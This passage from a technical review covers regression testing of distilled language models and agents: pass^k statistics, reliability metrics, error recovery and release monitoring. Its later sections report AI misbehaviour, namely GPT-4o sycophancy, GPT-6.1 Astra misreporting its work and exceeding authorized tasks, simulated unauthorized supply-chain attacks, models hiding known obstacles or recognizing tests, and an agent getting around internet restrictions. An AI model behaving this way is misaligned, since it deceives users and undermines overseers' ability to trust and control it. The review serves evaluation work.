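Position doesn't apply to counting tasks, because their evidence is spread throughout the text, so the grid has 100 cells. With 100 items in each cell, testing the student and its starting checkpoint takes 20,000 runs. That many items per cell is enough to detect a collapse, but not a loss of two or three points. A team can choose in advance the few cells that matter most to its users and give those more items and a paired test with a fixed margin. Using the same documents and questions at every length and position makes the cells easier to compare. Asking each question without the document as well shows whether a change comes from reading or from memory.

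Averaging the cells would discard most of this information. *Shuffle the Context* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of self-distillation to make a model less sensitive to position. The model reads the same text twice, once with a gap inserted in the numbering of its tokens, and learns to make the same predictions both times. At 64K, an 8B Llama model trained this way averaged 69.3 on RULER, compared with 57.3 after ordinary long-context training. It scored higher on one difficult needle task (82.6 compared with 31.0) but lower on following variables (43.9 compared with 70.4). A developer who saw only the averages would choose the new method, even for a coding assistant that has to follow variables through long programs.

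Averages over length have the same weakness. The 70B Apertus model's mean RULER score across the six lengths rose from 72.6 after context extension to 76.1 at the end of training, although its score at 256K fell by 5.4 points. The mean also depends on which lengths the team included. Without the 8K and 16K tests, the gain would shrink from 3.4 points to 2.6.

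## Agent reliability measured by repeated runs

An agent's success rate can hide a loss of consistency, just as an average over input lengths can hide a loss at one length. An agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a customer database and reading what they return. Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report the share of tasks that succeeded. That share estimates average success but doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same tasks on a second try.

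### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of single runs. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt. The agents differ in pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and in pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent, a task with success probability $p$ has a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$ and a pass^k of $p^k$.

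| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | Over 99.9% | 17% |

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to tests of code generation, where a programmer can try several answers and keep one that works, and so would prefer B. A company that lets an agent process refunds unattended would prefer A, because the company can learn which 20 kinds of request to send to a person. If A were the model before distillation and B the same model afterward, a test suite that ran each task once would show no regression.

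Nobody knows $p$ in practice, so evaluators run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $s_t$. Averaging over all $T$ tasks gives

$$\text{pass\^{}k}=\frac1T\sum_t\frac{\binom{s_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass@k}=\frac1T\sum_t\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-s_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction in the first formula is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded.

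The number of runs should exceed $k$ by a good margin. If an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains nothing but successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. If the task's true success rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 17%. Nine successes would have given an estimate of 20%, and ten would have given 100%. The estimator is correct on average, but with ten runs of a single task it is too noisy to use. With 80 successes in 100 runs, it gives 15.6%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives far too high an estimate with ten runs, about 29% on average for this task. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, and so does a smaller $k$. A team that can do only five runs per task would do better to report pass^2 or pass^3 than pass^5.

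Real agents fall between A and B. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs and solved 25% of tasks in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2% in all eight, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter agent's score on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, fell from 81.6% for one run to 56.1% for four. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted one group of 48 tasks three times each and solved 26 at least once and 15 every time.

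Agents with similar average success rates can differ in pass^k. In *GRADUS* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning (not distilled) had an average success rate of 0.89 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.5. Its pass^3 was 0.78, compared with 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.5.

*SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^k by average success. This ratio can mislead in a regression test. Suppose a starting checkpoint always solves 50 of 100 tasks and solves the other 50 half the time. Its average is 75%, its pass^4 is 53%, and the ratio is 0.71. If a student still always solved the first 50 tasks but never solved the others, its average would fall to 50%, but its ratio would rise to 1, the maximum.

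### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what people mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics, all scored from 0 to 1.

Consistency covers outcomes, actions and resources. Let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$. Outcome consistency is

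$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

Two further metrics compare the actions in each pair of runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Each metric equals 1 minus the average distance between the paired runs. Resource consistency is $\exp(-\overline{\mathrm{CV}})$, where the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the cost, time or number of calls, divided by its mean.

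Robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with normal accuracy:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\,1\right)$$

The researchers calculate it separately for tool failures, for changes such as a new date format, and for reworded instructions.

Predictability covers the agent's confidence in its own work. Its metrics are 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), a discrimination score, and 1 minus the Brier score, which also summarizes the dimension. The discrimination score uses the formula for strict pairwise ranking (SPR), not the usual AUROC.

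Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. If $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, then

$$R_{\text{saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

An agent that does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks would still score 0.99 on safety, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three dimensions.

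Outcome consistency can also mislead when read alone. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36, but an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. If a student's success rate on a task falls from 50% to zero, its score on that task rises from 0 to 1. The metric therefore has to appear beside accuracy or pass^k. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because a few runs often look more uniform than the agent's behavior really is. The robustness ratio can also improve when an agent gets worse, since it rises if normal accuracy falls to the level the agent already had under faults.

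Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, running code and reading files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, from which they kept 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They had each agent attempt every task five times. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, injected faults with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the tools, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

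Accuracy rose steadily over the two years covered, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low throughout. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. Most handled tool failures and format changes well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

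The results on confidence are less clear. Rabanser and colleagues say that calibration improved noticeably and that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench. But their detailed plots for τ-bench show that all the agents were severely overconfident, with only the newer Claude models doing modestly better. For most models, confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing solved tasks from failed ones. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models mean little.

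Rabanser and colleagues found that the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones, which matters for distillation because it usually produces small models. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. But a small model that reliably fails the hard tasks would also be consistent, and they suspect this explains some of the higher consistency on GAIA's harder levels. Pass^k would help distinguish the two explanations, because consistent failure doesn't raise it.

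One objection to this approach is that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that point. Agents A and B support the reply, since they are equally accurate but have very different uses. A stronger criticism is that the researchers turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it, which they acknowledge may overestimate reliability in ordinary use. They also compared released products with one another rather than with the checkpoints those products started from, so the study can't show what any training step did.

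### Testing the tasks solved in every run

A regression test needs to pair results by task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), using OSWorld, a benchmark of office, web and file tasks on a simulated desktop computer. They ran each task three times under each condition and counted it as reliably solved only if all three runs succeeded. They applied McNemar's test to the tasks that gained or lost this status. They also compared the number of successes per task using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which could also detect a change from one success to two.

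They compared conditions, not models before and after training. These are some of the results:

| Change | Agent | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Net change in tasks reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling | Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% | −20 |
| No random sampling | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% | +20 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% | −20 |
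| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48 |
| Plan drawn from earlier runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 71.3% | 67.3% → 63.2% | −15 |
| Plan drawn from earlier runs | Kimi 2.5 | 55.5% → 56.7% | 38.2% → 43.5% | +19 |

All six changes were statistically significant on at least one of the tests. The two rows for plans show why the average isn't enough. Claude's average fell by only 1.8 points, which a developer running each task once could easily dismiss as noise, but the share of tasks it solved every time fell by 4.1 points. Kimi's average barely rose, but it became reliable on 19 more tasks than it became unreliable on.

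The net count is more trustworthy than a list of the tasks that changed. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it in all three runs, so an unchanged agent would gain or lose the "reliable" label on about half of such tasks when retested. These gains and losses tend to cancel in the net count. A team that wants to know which tasks a student has lost needs more than three runs.

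A regression test should use the sampling settings that users will have, even though this makes the results noisier, because turning off random sampling made one agent less reliable and another more so. Vague instructions can also make an agent look unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote clearer versions by consulting the grading scripts and spelling out what the scripts checked, such as an exact file path. This raised success from zero to 100% on a task that involved adding a researcher's citation record to a spreadsheet. Before the change, the agent may have been doing something reasonable that the grader didn't accept, and a student that switched to such an approach would seem to have regressed.

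Simulated users also add variation. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities and found that the pass rate on the same task was 50% or 100%, depending on the personality. With only 19 conversations across five tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Varying the user's personality when repeating a task is still worthwhile, as long as both models are tested with the same users.

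### Agents distilled into small models

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solve factual and mathematical questions by searching Wikipedia and running Python code. They discarded the runs that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the rest, which makes this off-policy distillation. The students had already completed instruction tuning, so the researchers could compare each with its actual starting checkpoint. These are average scores over eight benchmarks:

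| Student size | Starting checkpoint, no tools | Starting checkpoint as an agent | Distilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.0% | 1.8% | 19.2% |
| 1.5B | 20.3% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| 3B | 29.2% | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| 7B | 33.2% | 36.5% | 39.9% |

The gains are real, but the middle column overstates them for the smaller models. Before distillation, these models often wrote code that the system couldn't read or run, and they did better when they reasoned only in text. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 20 points higher than its original checkpoint did in the agent harness, but about 8 points higher than that checkpoint did without tools.

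The averages also hide some losses. On OlymMATH, a set of 200 olympiad problems, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 10.0% to 5.5%, or from 20 correct answers to 11. Without results matched by problem, the p-value is about 0.09, so the drop may be due to chance. On MATH500, distillation raised the same model's score as an agent from 56.0% to 62.2%, but before distillation it had scored 71.8% by reasoning without tools. A user who switched from the original model to the distilled agent would therefore get fewer correct answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models' extensive training on written solutions explains this. They recovered part of the loss by starting each teacher run with the first step of the teacher's ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

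They also counted failures in the code itself. Smaller students wrote more code that the interpreter couldn't parse and more code that crashed. To reduce these errors, the agent generated eight candidate actions at each step, discarded those that failed, and chose the most common result among the rest. This improved most students' average scores, but it can hide a regression in the student's own ability to call tools, because the harness removes failed calls before they count. It also suits only actions that are safe to try several times, such as calculations but not refunds. A regression suite should record both the errors before any such filtering and the final score.

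The harness can change an agent's results in less obvious ways, such as by adding text to what the agent sees after each action. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such a harness and measures the success rate and, on two of its three benchmarks, a score that allows partial credit. A student trained with the added text may depend on it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that on one benchmark of tool calls, the effects of the model, the tools and the harness are confounded. Running the starting checkpoint and the student both with and without the added text would separate some of these effects.

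One reason to distil an agent is to cut costs, but costs can rise even when the model is smaller. Kang and colleagues found no significant difference in total tokens between 3-billion-parameter students trained to act as agents and those trained to reason in text. The agents used more tokens on factual questions, where they made several searches, and fewer on mathematics, where code did the repetitive work. Larger students searched more often. Smaller ones tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer, so fewer searches may reflect carelessness rather than efficiency. The most useful figure is the cost per solved task. If each attempt costs 2 cents and 40% succeed, a solved task costs 5 cents, not counting the work of finding and repairing the failures.

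An agent should also recognize when none of its tools fits. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for invented tool use by giving a model either no tool or only an irrelevant one. The system prompt in the irrelevant-tool test includes an instruction to call functions if necessary, which may make the model more likely to call one. As with refusals, each impossible task needs a solvable counterpart. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether agents refrain from acting when they should, and its case studies include missing information and irreversible actions.

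Measuring whether distillation changed an agent's consistency requires repeated runs of both the distilled agent and its starting checkpoint. Kang and colleagues used the right baseline, but their main results come from a single run per question, mostly without random sampling. Gu, Han and Zhou (2026), in *WRIT*, fine-tuned small models on about 2,000 simulated customer-service conversations and ran each test task four times. Their main result is that a 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.1's thinking turned off, on τ²-bench while using fewer tokens. That comparison shows what the small model can replace, but neither study's main result establishes whether training made an agent more or less consistent than the model it started from.

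### Recovering from mistakes

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, so its reliability depends on how often it recovers as well as how often it errs. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$ and repairs a mistake with probability $r$. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing $T$ steps is

$$\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^T$$

A starting checkpoint that errs on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of its mistakes completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. Now suppose that distillation halves the error rate to 2.5% but leaves the student unable to repair anything. It completes the same task 60% of the time. A test of individual tool calls would show an improvement from 95% to 97.5% correct, while the agent had become much less useful. (These numbers are invented, and real mistakes are rarely independent.)

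Something like this could happen when a student learns only from successful runs, as in the training by Kang and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues. Keeping only successful runs makes examples of recovery rarer but doesn't remove them all, because a successful run can contain a mistake and its repair. If a teacher errs in 20% of its runs and recovers in half of those, only one in nine of its successful runs contains a recovery. The student will probably err more often than that, and in different ways. Its mistakes then lead it into unfamiliar situations, which is the usual weakness of off-policy distillation. Gu and colleagues vary their simulated users, some of whom give a wrong date and correct it when challenged, but this teaches an agent to handle the user's mistakes rather than its own.

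No experiment described here isolates this effect, so it remains an argument, though some observations fit it. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) examined agents fine-tuned on runs by GPT-4.1. Distillation reduced their basic errors in calling tools, but on complex tasks they often repeated themselves until they ran out of steps or stopped with a wrong answer, while the teacher used what it had learned to change course. The study detects this repetition by measuring how much an agent's actions overlap in wording and meaning with its earlier ones, and a regression suite could do the same. But a small model may get stuck because of its size, regardless of its training data. To test the argument, researchers could train one copy of a checkpoint on flawless teacher runs and another on the same number of runs that include repairs, then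 cause the same errors in both and count the recoveries.

A student that imitates whole failed runs also learns the mistakes in them. *SteerDistill* (2026) has the teacher correct a run from the point just before an error. The paper describes a student that later recovered from errors without help. In one case, it tried to write to a file that didn't exist, created the file and tried again. In another, it fixed an invalid argument, found that nobody was logged in, logged in and sent the message. These two chosen cases are encouraging, but they can't show how often the student recovers or whether its starting checkpoint would have done the same. The method also supplies no corrections for a failed run when it has no successful run to refer to, so the hardest tasks may get the least help.

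Measured recovery depends on how the harness reports an error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied the error format for 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, without training any of them, in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. Llama models often stopped working on the task if the harness removed the failed call from the conversation. Keeping the failed call and reporting the error in a new user message avoided this. On a benchmark with explicit errors, the change raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on 24 tasks that also included silent data corruption. A student trained on runs in one format could therefore appear to have lost the ability to recover only because the test reports errors in another.

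## Regressions found around and after release

The tests described so far cover behaviour that somebody thought to check. Once a model is in use, many people make requests that no test suite contains, and they may notice a regression that every earlier test missed. Finding the cause is harder, because a release often changes the training data, reward, system prompt and serving software together, and outsiders can't retrain the model without one of these changes. Most detailed accounts also come from the developer, who knows the most but has a reputation to protect.

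Nobody has shown that distillation caused any of the regressions below, and in most cases it is unknown whether the developer used it. But a distilled model goes through the same kind of release and can fail in the same ways.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behavior, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI rolled back the update, and its account from that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the developers had focused too much on short-term feedback.

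OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time.

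The training may have involved some distillation, because OpenAI fine-tunes its models on answers written by people or by existing models. However, the suspected reward is part of the reinforcement learning that follows.

OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers disliked the change in tone, and some said the model felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

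The trial was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved.

The rollout took two days and ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

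A simple sycophancy test could involve asking the model a factual question, asking it again after the user has confidently stated a wrong answer, and counting how often the model abandons a correct answer. As with refusals, the test also needs the opposite case, in which the user is right. It would still miss encouragement of a rash decision, which may build up over a long conversation.

### When the weights have not changed

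A fault in the software that runs a model can look like a regression in the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's replies in August and September of that year to three such faults, none of which involved distillation.

| Fault | What went wrong | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for inputs of a million tokens | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
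| Server configuration | Very unlikely tokens got high probabilities, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English replies | Three models, for four to nine days |
| Compiler | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

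A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect even through the live service. Suppose misrouting ruins half the tasks it affects. In a test of 1,000 tasks, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would affect about eight tasks and ruin four, too few to distinguish from random variation. At 16%, it would ruin about 80. Real results would be more uneven, because a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again. A test run in a single session might therefore miss the fault completely or encounter it on nearly every task, so testers should spread their requests over many sessions.

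A team that changes the weights and the serving software together can find the source of a drop by testing all four combinations. Here is an invented example:

| | Old serving software | New serving software |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 82% | 76% |
| Student | 83% | 77% |

The four results together show that the student scores one point higher than the starting checkpoint and that the new software lowers scores by six. A team that compared only the starting checkpoint on the old software with the student on the new software would see a five-point loss and might blame distillation. Testing both models on both versions of the software is particularly useful for a distilled student, because a smaller model may run on different hardware from the model it replaces. The check also has to cover every platform. On Amazon's service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4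 requests, so a test run only there would probably have missed the problem.

### Changed habits and lost ability

Outsiders can compare versions of a released model if the developer keeps the old one available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not explained what it changed between them, so it is unknown whether distillation played a role.

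The most famous result came from asking GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, and some news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version labeled almost all of them prime, and the June version labeled almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

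In a revised paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. Their composites differed from Narayanan and Kapoor's, which could explain why the March score seems to contradict the claim that the model was guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and every other number prime would score about 84%. GPT-4 could therefore have reached its March score by checking the last digit, so the score doesn't establish that it could test for primes.

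The revised study does show a regression in following instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's score from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the request, and its replies averaged four characters, down from 638 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same behaviour. They also accept that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model, and that users gain little from knowing that a different prompt would still bring out the ability.

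The programming test results depended heavily on scoring. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as written fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%, though with only 50 problems this gain could be due to chance. Another test asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets. Success fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, with the June version consistently capitalizing the first letter, which would break a program that requires an exact match but hardly bother a person.

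To avoid these traps, a test set for a distilled student should have yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are half yes and half no, and some items that obvious shortcuts get wrong. Scoring content and format separately shows whether the student lost an ability or only changed how it formats answers. Repeating runs of the same version shows how much its answers vary by chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so randomness explains little of the change.

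### Release decisions in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the authorized task without checking with the user. The reports don't say whether OpenAI used distillation to train it.

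Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was also less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence and overreach may be connected, since an agent that won't stop at an obstacle may look for an unapproved way around it. A test suite that recorded only completed tasks would have counted the persistence as a gain and missed the overreach.

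Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a related change in GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute had found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains.

Later releases had mixed results. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in October and said it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to report what had blocked it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

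*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety summary for the November release. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), so OpenAI adjusted their refusals.

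OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with a known regression in honest reporting, although a regression of that kind had been one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The news reports on GPT-6.1 give no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether the later regression was smaller or OpenAI had relaxed its standard. A non-inferiority margin published before the tests would let them tell. According to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its test scores will hide a regression that appears only in the live system.

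### Canary release, monitoring and rollback

After a student passes its regression suite, a team can still limit the damage from whatever the suite missed. One step between the suite and release is to simulate real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that simulates deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool, to forecast misaligned behaviour.

In a canary release, a small share of live requests goes to the new model while the old one handles the rest. The team compares the two groups over the same days, so a holiday or a wave of new customers affects both. However, the groups make different requests, so the results can't be paired, and the test needs more data than a paired test would. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5%, with a one-sided 5% test, a team needs about 6,100 independent tasks in each group.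 The canary also has to run long enough for problems to appear, since a two-day run may reveal a crash in the student's tool calls but not advice that harms people over several months.

Monitoring continues after everyone has the new model. For a distilled student, a team might track refusals, cut-off replies, failed tool calls and complaints, and read a sample of transcripts where privacy rules allow. Complaint rates can change because the users have changed, so the team should also send a fixed set of test items through the live service every day. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Someone must also be ready to act on alerts. In a September 2026 training incident that Mint describes, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes that an agent had got around its internet restrictions, but the run continued for about another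 two and a half hours.

Rollback returns users to the last version that worked. It requires the old weights, system prompt and serving configuration, and the team must have agreed in advance who can order it and at what failure rate. Knowing which part failed also helps, since restoring the old weights would not have fixed Anthropic's routing problem. If the evidence comes from a test, someone should check the test before rolling back. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected its published HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

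Each confirmed failure should become a permanent test. The team reproduces the failure, removes private details, and writes several variations, along with cases that call for the opposite behaviour. The test is useful only if the faulty version fails it and the repaired version passes. Anthropic, for example, added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Tests built from an old model's failures can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to a set of difficult requests, some of them from production. If a team collects requests because the old model handled them badly, the set leaves out those that only the new model handles badly. Such a set is useful for checking that an old fault hasn't returned, but a fair comparison also needs requests chosen without regard to how either model performed.

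Developers can't roll back every student model. When a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with its R1-distilled models, people keep their own copies and may build other models on them. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.
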